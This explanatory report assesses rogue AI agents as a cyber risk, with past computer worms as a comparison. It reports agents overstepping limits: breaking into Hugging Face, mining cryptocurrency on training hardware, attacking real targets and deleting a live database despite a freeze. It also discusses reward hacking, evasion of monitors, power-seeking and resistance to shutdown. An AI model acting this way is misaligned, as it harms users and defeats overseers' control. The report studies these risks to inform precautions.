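# Rogue AI systems as a cyber risk: arguments, evidence, forecasts and precautions

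## What a rogue AI system is and how software harms networks

A rogue AI system is an artificial intelligence system that takes harmful actions its developers or users did not authorise, whatever the cause. The idea that machines might escape human control is decades old, but it stayed mostly theoretical while AI programs only produced text or predictions and a person decided what to do with them. That changed with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out many steps on their own. An agent can therefore delete files, send payments or log in to a server. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other organisations disclosed cases of their own.

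Software that learns and acts by itself can already damage computer networks on a small scale without anyone intending it, as some of the cases below show. People disagree about how large the damage could get, and about whether the evidence supports any numerical estimate of its likelihood.

### Misuse, faults and AI systems that exceed their authority

Damage can start with a person misusing AI, an ordinary software fault, or an AI system pursuing a task or goal beyond its authority.

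Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' opinions, gave the example of coding cheaper and more effective malware, meaning software built to do harm. In a fictional story in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), an inexperienced hacker uses a company's AI system, which does what the hacker wants, to attack a large bank's network, and gets further than any previous hacker.

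Heartbleed, which Hendrycks and colleagues also mention, is an example of an ordinary fault. It was a programming mistake in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let outsiders read data from a server's memory, and nobody noticed it for years. No one had planned it, and the program had no aim of its own.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a different kind of incident, in which an AI system exceeded its authority. The team was training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. Early one morning, the company's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team took it for a conventional security incident, possibly a misconfigured network or a break-in. But the alerts kept recurring, and when the team checked the training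 logs, it found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Among other things, the agent had diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. The agent had not been prompted to do this, and its tasks did not require it.

A break-in, a misconfiguration and an agent's unauthorised action can all set off the same alarm, and in this case the team needed the agent's own logs to tell which had happened. The team's explanation, that the mining was a side effect of reinforcement learning, fits those logs but remains a hypothesis.

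Some cases fall between misuse and unprompted action. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on software that restricts what agents may do, describes prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in a web page or email that someone else's agent will read. It also describes a case with no attacker, where an agent whose search found nothing collected a site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. The difference matters for assigning blame. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) points out that people who build a system for unlawful ends are fairly directly responsible for its conduct, while legal categories are harder to apply when nobody planned it.

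Unplanned harm is common among the known cases. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the 72 they labelled as causing real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The share may be very different once unreported incidents are included.

### Three meanings of "rogue"

Writers use "rogue" for at least three different things, and a good deal of talking past one another comes from this.

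Hendrycks and colleagues use "rogue AI" to mean "systems that pursue goals against our interests". *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) uses "rogue" in much the same way, but adds that the system has escaped human control.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR judged that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at that time, but not highly robust ones.

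News coverage uses "rogue" more loosely, for an agent that went beyond its assigned task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used the word for an episode at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents working on a cybersecurity exercise took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. METR's definition does not fit this episode because AISI had started the agents itself. The definition by hostile goals also fits poorly, because the agents were trying to solve the challenge that AISI had set.

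This report uses "rogue AI system" as defined at the start, which is closest to the everyday meaning but requires harm. The definition relies on permissions and effects because they leave records, while nobody can yet reliably determine an AI system's goals. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), which reviews 22 incident reports, likewise treats an action as out of scope if it addresses a resource outside the set that the operator sanctioned, "regardless of intent". This report's definition therefore puts a careless deletion in the same category as a hypothetical AI system seeking conquest. Although the word "rogue" suggests malice, many of the cases lack it, and meeting the definition is not by itself evidence of hostile goals.

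"Loss of control" is a narrower and more serious term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both AI systems actively undermining control and people passively giving it up. The agents in AISI's incident were rogue in the sense used here, but AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so it was nowhere near a loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

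### How an agent reaches into a network

An agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. By itself, the model keeps no memory between uses and cannot interact with other machines. The software around it, which engineers call the scaffold, supplies standing instructions, a memory, tools and control logic. The scaffold passes the task to the model, the model writes a request to use a tool, and the scaffold carries out the request and returns the result. This loop may run for a few steps or for thousands.

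Reinforcement learning also works by repetition. The model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt, for instance by checking whether the finished code passes its tests. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score only approximates what the designers want, so a model can earn a high score in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

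Developers usually train and test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program from other systems and the internet. The degree of isolation varies. AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. The agents used that access to reach real targets without breaking out of the sandbox.

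An agent can get into a system it should not access in two main ways. It can use a credential, which is a password, key or saved sign-in that shows a computer who the user is and what they may do. An agent with a working credential does not have to break the system's protections. Without one, it needs a software flaw, which is a mistake in a program that opens a way around the program's protections, and an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or control. For example, attackers wrote exploits that used the Heartbleed flaw to extract data.

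A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It typically enters one machine through a flaw, uses that machine to look for others with the same flaw, and copies itself to them. Because every new copy can search too, the number of infected machines can grow exponentially. Worms long predate modern AI and don't need to be able to learn.

Whether an agent does damage depends on the network as well as on the agent. Bouke puts this as a product:

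e = a × b

Here *a* is the chance that an agent tries something out of scope on a given attempt, *b* is the chance that its surroundings allow the action to succeed, and *e* is the chance that an out-of-scope effect occurs. For example, if an agent tries something out of scope on one attempt in a hundred, and the network blocks nine in ten of those attempts, an out-of-scope effect occurs about once in a thousand attempts. Halving either *a* or *b* halves *e*. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, the surroundings did not block the action. Bouke acknowledges that the two factors are not fully independent, because an agent's behaviour depends partly on what its surroundings make possible and on which earlier attempts they blocked.

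### Four kinds of damage

An intruder, human or machine, can steal, alter or destroy data, disable a service, or use up computing capacity. Heartbleed exposed servers to data theft. In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to alter data by proposing a malicious change to a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it.

In the best-known case of an AI agent destroying data, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr, in July 2025. The user had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Nobody had attacked the agent. It had a task that seemed to require a database change, and it had credentials for the live system.

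According to the incident report, the cause was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. Wang and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the situation offline in two versions, one where the software's tests ran against the live records and one where they ran against a temporary database. Current AI models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. This supports a mundane reading of the incident, in which the agent ran into a hazard that a careful engineer would have removed beforehand.

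Software can disrupt service in much the same way. Wang and colleagues mention that Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, removed the live infrastructure of a site called DataTalks.Club. Software can also use up capacity, as ROME did by mining cryptocurrency. A worm that does nothing except spread is another example, because its traffic alone can clog a network.

These kinds of damage differ in how well the victim can recover. An operator can restart a service, or restore a deleted database if there is a backup. The victim can't undo the theft of data. Altered data may be the most awkward, because the owner has to notice the change before anyone can undo it.

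### Self-improvement and self-replication

Much of the worry about larger damage concerns AI systems that get better, or more numerous, without people deciding that they should. Self-improvement means that an AI system changes its own code, tools or training, or builds a more capable successor. The term covers processes with very different costs and risks. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, offer a notation that helps to keep them apart. They write an agent as a pair,

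A = (θ, Σ)

where θ (theta) stands for the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold.

An agent that rewrites its own tools, instructions or memory changes Σ but not θ. This is fast, takes few resources and is fairly easy to reverse, and it may require little more than permission to edit some files. In Ren and colleagues' scheme, the scaffold also contains safety constraints, so an agent that can freely edit its scaffold could in principle change those constraints too.

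Further training changes θ. A training procedure updates the model using the agent's attempts and their scores. Ren and colleagues describe this as slower and much more expensive than editing the scaffold, but with lasting effects that carry over to many tasks at once. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that both edits its scaffold and updates its model's weights. Ren and colleagues' definition of self-improvement requires a durable change, so it excludes an agent that only keeps notes during one task and loses them afterwards.

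Building a successor means creating a more capable AI system, which may share neither θ nor Σ with the old one. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that if machines could design better machines, the result might be an "intelligence explosion". So far, people and AI systems do this work together. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude was generating more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebases, and that reviewing this code had become a bottleneck.

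Self-replication means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself on another machine, which requires no change to θ or Σ. The mathematician John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, from the late 1940s, distinguished between the mechanism that builds a new machine and the description that the mechanism copies. For an AI agent, the description is a set of files, which any computer can duplicate. It is harder to find hardware that can run a large model, and to pay for it or seize it. This is why *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* treats the ability to acquire resources, including computing power, as a key component of self-replication. In a partial form of self-replication, an agent copies only its scaffold and the copy keeps using the original model over the internet, so whoever hosts the model can cut the copy off.

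Replication and improvement can occur separately, as in an ordinary worm, which only replicates, or a model in further training, which only improves. A rogue deployment in METR's sense requires neither, since agents could run unnoticed on their developer's own computers. The combination alarms people because a system that both spread and improved might outpace the repairs that have stopped worms in the past.

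### What the evidence can show

Theory can explain how an AI system might cause harm that nobody intended, and which assumptions the argument needs, but not how often such harm would occur. The history of computer worms provides real figures for how fast they spread and how much they cost, but those programs could not learn or plan.

Laboratory tests show what AI systems can do, and sometimes what they tend to do, under conditions that the testers chose. Rates from such tests are a poor guide to rates under other conditions. Bouke gives a simple example in which an agent is as likely to overstep as to finish its task on any given attempt. If each chance is 1% per attempt, the probability of overstepping within ten attempts is about 9%. If each is 10%, it is about 45%. The odds between finishing and overstepping are even in both cases, so a tester who reports only those odds, or only a rate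 at a single limit on attempts, leaves out information a forecaster needs. None of the 102 safety evaluations that Bouke examined reported everything needed for a full estimate.

Incident reports show that something has happened under conditions nobody planned, but rarely how often it happens, because people seldom count the uneventful runs. AISI did count them, but warned that it could not say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they gathered, and found two that the original sources contradicted. Their offline rebuilds of incidents give some evidence about causes. Across all the rebuilds, agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions when the supposed cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent.

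Forecasts are attempts to turn this evidence into probabilities. Some start from a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened. Others rely on surveys of experts, mathematical models of risk, or superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. A forecast is about as reliable as its inputs, but anyone can check it once its date has passed, which is an advantage over the other kinds of evidence.

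## Why learning systems might cause damage nobody intended

There are four main arguments for how AI systems could damage networks without anyone intending it. They concern reward hacking, goals that help with almost any other goal, self-improvement, and copying with variation. The arguments are mostly independent of each other. For example, a system could cheat at its tasks without ever improving itself, and a program could in principle evolve without having goals.

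### Reward hacking

The argument from reward hacking goes like this:

1. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common.
2. The score only approximates what the designers want, so some forbidden behaviour scores well.
3. Agents make so many attempts in training that some will stumble on that behaviour.
4. Training will therefore strengthen some forbidden behaviour, and agents may carry it over into real work.

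The first premise is close to a definition. *Signed RL Environments* (2026), a paper on making scores harder to fake, supports the second. Public training environments usually compute the score from the final result of an attempt, such as whether the code passes its tests or whether a database ends up in the right state. The score doesn't reflect how the agent achieved that result. If the task is to retrieve a file, an agent that has permission to open it and an agent that bypasses its access controls earn the same score.

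The third premise is that training runs are large enough for rare behaviour to occur many times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks while training its Beam model. In a run of that size, behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts would occur about a hundred times. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models found loopholes by chance, were rewarded for using them, and then used them more.

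An invented example shows how strong the pressure can be. Suppose an agent has two ways to complete a task. The honest route succeeds 5% of the time, a forbidden route succeeds 40% of the time, and success earns a reward R. On average an honest attempt earns 0.05R and a forbidden one 0.40R, so training pushes the agent towards the forbidden route. Now suppose a monitor detects 10% of forbidden attempts and deducts a penalty P each time. Honesty pays better only if

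0.05R > 0.40R − 0.10P, which means P > 3.5R.

So the penalty must exceed 3.5 times the reward. (If a detected agent also forfeits the reward, the figure is 3.1.) In general, the ratio of penalty to reward must exceed the gap between the two success rates divided by the chance of detection. If the monitor detects only 1% of forbidden attempts, the penalty must exceed 35 times the reward. Making the agent better at honest work allows a much smaller penalty. If the honest route succeeded 30% of the time and detection stayed at 10%, the penalty would only have to exceed the reward.

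How quickly the forbidden route takes over depends on how common it already is. The replicator equation, a simple model from evolutionary biology, gives

dx/dt = c × g × x(1 − x)

where *x* is the share of attempts that use the forbidden route, *g* is that route's advantage in average score, and *c* sets the speed of learning. Growth is slow while *x* is small, because training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If *g* stays constant, going from 0.01% of attempts to 1% takes about as long as going from 1% to 50%. A developer who inspected a few dozen attempts at the halfway point would probably see nothing wrong.

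Real training is messier than this, because a model practises many tasks at once and what it learns on one can affect the others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework, called trait selection decomposition, for why some traits of a model spread during reinforcement learning. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and van der Weij and colleagues verified it across several training set-ups. One trait that worries researchers is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader (the automated process that scores the model) will reward and then doing that.

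An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, used a toy model to arrive at the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An AI system can practice a task-specific trick only on that task, but it can practice thinking about the grader on all of them. In the model, reward-seeking displaces the task-specific tricks if it starts out more effective than they are, or if the AI system gets better at it faster. With enough different tasks, this can happen even when reward-seeking is very rare at the start. The essay describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as treating every attempt as either entirely reward-seeking or not at all.

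*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that reward-seeking grows during training. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on those in which it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's honesty depend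 more on what it believed the grader would reward.

One objection is that designers can fix all this because they control the score. *Signed RL Environments* proposes checking every requirement of a task, including how the agent did it, against records that the agent cannot write, and giving a reward only if every check passes. The second premise is then false, but only where designers have thought of the requirements beforehand and the records cover them.

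Penalising detected cheating can also teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026). In the example above, suppose the forbidden route comes in two variants that succeed equally often, and the monitor detects the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. A penalty of four times the reward cuts the first variant's average reward to zero but leaves the second's at 0.36R, still seven times the average for acting honestly. The designers would see detected cheating fall and might conclude that the penalty had worked. Hu and colleagues instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments this also prevented cheating that the monitors could not detect, though they used only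 small models and simple monitors.

A different objection is that cheating on particular tasks need not turn into a general disposition. A model can earn high scores without any notion of a grader. At the extreme, it could memorise a good action for every situation in training. The o3 result also may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed replication on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The difference might come from the variety of training, as the toy model would suggest, or from its amount, but that is a guess until someone deliberately varies both.

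The weaker version of the argument, that AI systems take unintended actions to score well, is well supported. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as doing this routinely, for example by training on the test set or downplaying problems, and Hu and colleagues link reward hacking to real incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. One striking result supports the stronger version, that training produces a system that pursues reward in whatever setting it is placed, but a failed replication counts against it. Redwood Research itself calls the present misbehaviour "somewhat incoherent".

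### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve something else, just as people want money for what it buys. The argument from instrumental goals is in one respect more worrying than reward hacking. Reward hacking requires a flawed score, but this argument is meant to apply even to a system whose goal looks harmless.

1. Some AI systems choose actions by how well those actions serve a goal.
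2. Access, resources and continued operation help with a wide range of goals.
3. Such systems will therefore tend to seek access, resources and continued operation, whatever their goals are, unless designers take precautions.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, because a robot that is off wins no games and one with more computing power wins more of them. The robot's goal includes nothing about computers or people, so any damage to networks would be an unintended by-product of pursuing wins at chess.

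Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with some reward, and always picks the actions that earn the most reward in the long run. They define a state's power as, roughly, the reward such an agent could expect to earn from there, averaged over many possible goals.

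In a simple example, an agent can go left to a single final outcome, or right to a room from which it can choose any of three others. If the agent's goal ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite lies to the right three times out of four. Being switched off resembles going left, since it leaves only one outcome. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind for environments with certain symmetries, where one choice offers matching versions of everything the other offers, plus others. In these environments, the best policy for most goals is to keep the larger set of options open.

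The theorems assume that the agent behaves optimally and always knows what state it is in. They define "most goals" by shuffling which outcome carries which reward, so no goal counts as more natural than another. A trained language model is not optimal, has incomplete information, and gets whatever goals it has from human text and a developer's training. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later showed that optimality is not essential, and that similar results hold for many decision procedures that designers could point at different goals. Their result still leaves open which goals real systems have.

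In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputed the second premise. Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with random desires would tend to choose, and found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. Gallow did not find a general bias towards acquiring resources, improving oneself or staying in existence. An agent with random desires may be as likely to want an outcome where it has few resources as one where it has many. Gallow concluded that the results give at best weak support to the view that very capable AI would probably cause a catastrophe.

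Defenders of the argument have a decent reply for the case of networks. People ask agents to fix software, find information or make money rather than giving them random goals, and a working password or a spare server very often helps with such tasks. Access to a machine is also about as clear an example of gaining later choices as one could find, so Gallow's third bias covers part of the risk. But if the argument depends on the goals people actually give agents, it also depends on the limits they set with those goals. For example, an agent whose task ends this afternoon has little reason to secure computing power for next year.

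Højmark and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward-seeking model. One seeks the grader's approval for its own sake, and the other seeks it to protect another aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Both behave well while the grader is watching, which makes them hard to tell apart in tests. The second kind has no reason to keep behaving well once graders stop supervising it or can no longer affect that aim. The researchers' experiments do not separate the two, so the o3 results do not show whether the model had any further aim.

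### Self-improvement

An agent that cheats or grabs resources is limited by its abilities. The argument from self-improvement holds that those limits could move quickly:

1. AI systems can build AI systems that are more capable than themselves.
2. Each improvement makes the next one easier.
3. People cannot check the changes much faster than they do now.
4. Capability, along with any fault introduced on the way, could therefore outrun the people responsible for it.

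Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) distinguishes three kinds of software that change themselves. Some programs only modify their code, such as viruses that do so as a disguise. Others get better at a fixed kind of task. Recursive self-improvement is more demanding because the system must get better at improving itself. Yampolskiy would count designing a faster type of memory as recursive self-improvement, but not buying more memory.

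Most self-improvement slows and then stops, because the system finds the easy gains first. Yampolskiy describes a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to itself. It might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, and after a few more passes it stops improving. If each gain kept shrinking in that proportion, the program would never become more than about 24% faster than it was at the start.

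The optimistic or alarming case, depending on one's view, relies on what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. If that holds at every step, a chain of small improvements leads to superhuman performance. A standard equation shows how much depends on it:

dI/dt = kIᵃ

Here *I* is capability, *k* is a constant, and *a* describes how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. Capability's proportional growth rate is kIᵃ⁻¹. This rate falls as the system improves if *a* is below 1, and stays constant if *a* equals 1, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *a* is above 1, the rate rises, and the equation gives infinite capability after a finite time. Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. The results below assume that the first doubling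 takes a year.

| Value of *a* | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 7% longer than the last | 14 years |
| 1 | Always a year | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter than the last | 7.5 years |
| 2 | Half as long as the last | Just under 2 years |

No real system becomes infinitely capable, so for *a* above 1 the equation must stop applying at some point. In the middle rows, runaway growth and growth that eventually slows look nearly the same at first, because their second doublings differ by less than two months. Estimating *a* from only a few years of growth therefore requires very good data. There is also no agreed unit of capability, and the choice of scale can change the answer, because a quantity that grows exponentially on one scale grows in a straight line on a logarithmic one.

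Yampolskiy lists several limits on recursive self-improvement. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can perform. Some problems, such as checkers, have a best solution that a system cannot improve on once it has found it. Others are unsolvable at any level of intelligence, or so demanding that only more hardware helps. It is also unclear whether a system can deliberately invent something more capable than itself, and therefore more complex. Yampolskiy called this the fundamental open problem of the field, and in 2015 knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. Researchers have since begun to test the early steps with agents that edit their own code.

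Self-improvement is a safety problem because a new version of a system may not keep the aims and limits of the old one. Yampolskiy points out that a proof of safety applies only to one particular piece of code, so a system that rewrites itself needs a new proof after every change. Re-proving slightly altered code may be easier than starting afresh, however.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) examines the safety of AI systems that improve themselves, which companies are now trying to build. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, without detailed instructions. The system completed every step without help, but the resulting model was poor. Conitzer treats this as evidence that AI can carry out the steps, which falls well short of showing that it can build a system better than itself.

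Conitzer's main complaint is that people discussing recursive self-improvement imagine different outcomes. At a meeting in October 2026, a working group tried to list the conditions under which starting it would make sense, and its suggestions ranged from fixing software flaws to stopping an AI system from sending probes across the universe. Conitzer thinks the members had three different systems in mind: a stronger version of current AI that hacks and proves theorems more easily but stays within computers, one that acts directly in the physical world through robots and factories, and one whose thinking people cannot follow at all. Better cybersecurity is a sensible preparation for the first but probably not for the last. Conitzer argues that nobody can assert that recursive self-improvement is safe, because nobody has a good way of telling which system to expect.

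Conitzer uses a game between two parties, such as companies or countries, to show why someone might start such a process despite the damage. A party that starts one gains a benefit of 1, and each process started causes expected damage *r* to both parties. If *r* is below 1/2, both parties are better off if both start than if neither does. If *r* is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does better by starting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had started. If *r* is above 1, a party loses more than it gains by starting, so neither should start.

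If one process would destroy everything as thoroughly as two, and *r* is above 1, it is stable for both parties to hold back. It is also stable for both to go ahead, because a party whose rival has already started can gain the benefit without adding to the damage. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but if each expects the other to light them anyway, abstaining does not make the house safer. The parties can avoid this outcome by coordinating. Under this model, that could be easier than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

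The best argument against the runaway picture is that recursive improvement would still face bottlenecks. Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), which Conitzer quotes, argues that it would not immediately change industry or society, because drug trials would still take years and elections would still happen on schedule. This is persuasive for medicine but less so for computer networks, where an AI system can try an attack, see the result and try again within minutes. Damage to networks requires only that attacking ability improve faster than defenders repair flaws, for long enough to matter, which can happen even if *a* is not above 1. Defenders can use the same systems to find and fix flaws, so either side could improve faster.

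### Replication with variation

The last argument does not depend on machines being highly intelligent, and the World Economic Forum essay *AI weeds* presents it as a warning about rather stupid ones. Joelle Jenny, a former diplomat, wrote the essay to explain "A Tangled Web", a scenario Jenny had contributed to the Forum's 2018 Global Risks Report.

1. Developers will build programs that act on their own, copy themselves, move between machines, hide, and change their own code.
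2. Some altered copies will spread better than others, and those will leave more copies.
3. The programs will therefore evolve to spread, whatever their makers wanted, and will clog memory and bandwidth.

Jenny imagines this starting with general-purpose programs that tidy up computer systems or manage data along a supply chain. Developers give them more autonomy because it is useful, and nobody needs to intend harm. In this scenario, the programs gradually clog the internet rather than making it collapse suddenly, though Jenny also pictures them reaching air traffic control and medical implants.

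The conclusion follows from the premises well enough, because anything that copies itself with inherited variation and competes for resources will evolve. The ecologist Thomas Ray demonstrated this in the early 1990s with Tierra, a system in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Some of their descendants were parasites that used other programs' copying code. But Ray had designed a virtual computer for these programs, with a simple language in which they often still worked after random changes. Such changes are much more likely to break ordinary software.

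The argument has a serious gap because it assumes both that enough altered copies keep working and that people are slow to remove them. If each program makes five copies before someone removes it, and 30% of the copies work, each generation is one and a half times the size of the last, but if only 10% work, each generation is half the size of the last and the programs die out. Viruses that change their own code to avoid detection have existed for decades, but Yampolskiy notes that those changes leave the underlying algorithm the same, so selection has little to work on.

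Jenny also treats several decisions that people would have to make as inevitable. It argues that useful programs must be able to hide because antivirus software would otherwise interfere with them, but an administrator can add them to a list of approved programs. There is no obvious commercial reason to combine hiding, copying and self-modification in one product, and there are many legal reasons not to.

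The brittleness problem is easing, because a language model edits code deliberately and can test the result, so far more of the altered copies would work than under random mutation. But such a program still faces the usual limits on self-replication, since it needs either expensive hardware or a provider that can cut it off. The argument would be stronger if small models that run on ordinary computers became good enough to rewrite and test their own code. For now, the process it describes is possible but several parts are missing, and it is the weakest of the four arguments as a forecast.

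### What each argument predicts

If these arguments describe the world, each should leave different traces in laboratory tests, training records and incident reports.

| Argument | What one should observe if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Overstepping is concentrated where it raises the score, becomes more common during training, and falls when designers fix the score | Agents overstep just as often where it cannot help the score |
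| Instrumental goals | Agents with very different tasks all gather access or avoid shutdown, including beyond what the task needs | Agents stop gathering access once they have enough for the task |
| Self-improvement | Equal gains arrive faster and faster while staff and computing stay the same | Gains shrink with each round, or speed up only as spending rises |
| Replication with variation | Copies in the wild acquire changes that nobody wrote, and the changes help them spread | Copies stay identical, break, or disappear after a clean-up |

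A single incident will often fit more than one row. When the Alibaba team's ROME agent diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, it acquired a resource that its task did not call for, as the argument from instrumental goals predicts. The team explained the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which fits reward hacking or perhaps an accident of training. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would need to know whether mining ever raised the agent's score and whether the agent later used what it had gained. Password theft is similarly ambiguous. An agent that steals a password because an exercise rewards a solution should have no use for it once the exercise ends, but an agent that seeks access for later use should keep it.

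## What past computer worms show about speed and damage

Long before AI agents existed, people released worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, and these did harm their makers had not planned. They are the closest historical precedent for software escaping its makers' control. The comparison is imperfect because people released all four worms below deliberately, and at least two were attacks from the start. But these cases show what harm the worms did and what ended it.

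The name "worm" comes from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at Xerox built the first programs with that name, which moved between the company's computers to share out work. One night the researchers left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed machines.

### Four worms

In autumn 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell University, wrote a worm to show how poor network security was. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, describes the plan. The worm was supposed to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody would notice. Before copying itself to a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself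 anyway one time in seven. He expected any surplus copies to disappear when people switched their computers off, which they typically did every week or two.

The one-in-seven ratio was far too high. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) mentions a machine at the University of Chicago that logged over 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If one in seven of those had left a copy behind, the machine would have been running more than 30 copies by 7:30. Overload made this worse, because copies on a busy machine sometimes failed to detect each other and so kept running.

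Morris released the worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. Princeton's main computer crashed soon after midnight. Morris had already contacted a friend at Harvard, who anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm at 3:34 a.m., but the network was so clogged that the message took more than 24 hours to get through. Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the fixes that researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere were sending out. Those fixes cleared the worm from most sites by Friday evening, two days after its release.

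The 1988 Morris worm destroyed no files. The harm was lost computing time and staff time, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. GAO traced the often-repeated figure of 6,000 infected computers to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's machines. Someone had then applied that percentage to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.

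Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was even simpler. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched the year before. The entire worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet and contained no instructions to steal or delete anything. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. The worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

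Slammer did all its harm through the traffic it generated. Each copy sent out packets as fast as its machine or network allowed, which saturated connections and crashed network equipment. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. Within an hour many sites were filtering out the worm's packets, which relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. The filtering also caused unusually little disruption, since little else used the same channel. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had used a channel that ordinary web traffic needs, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

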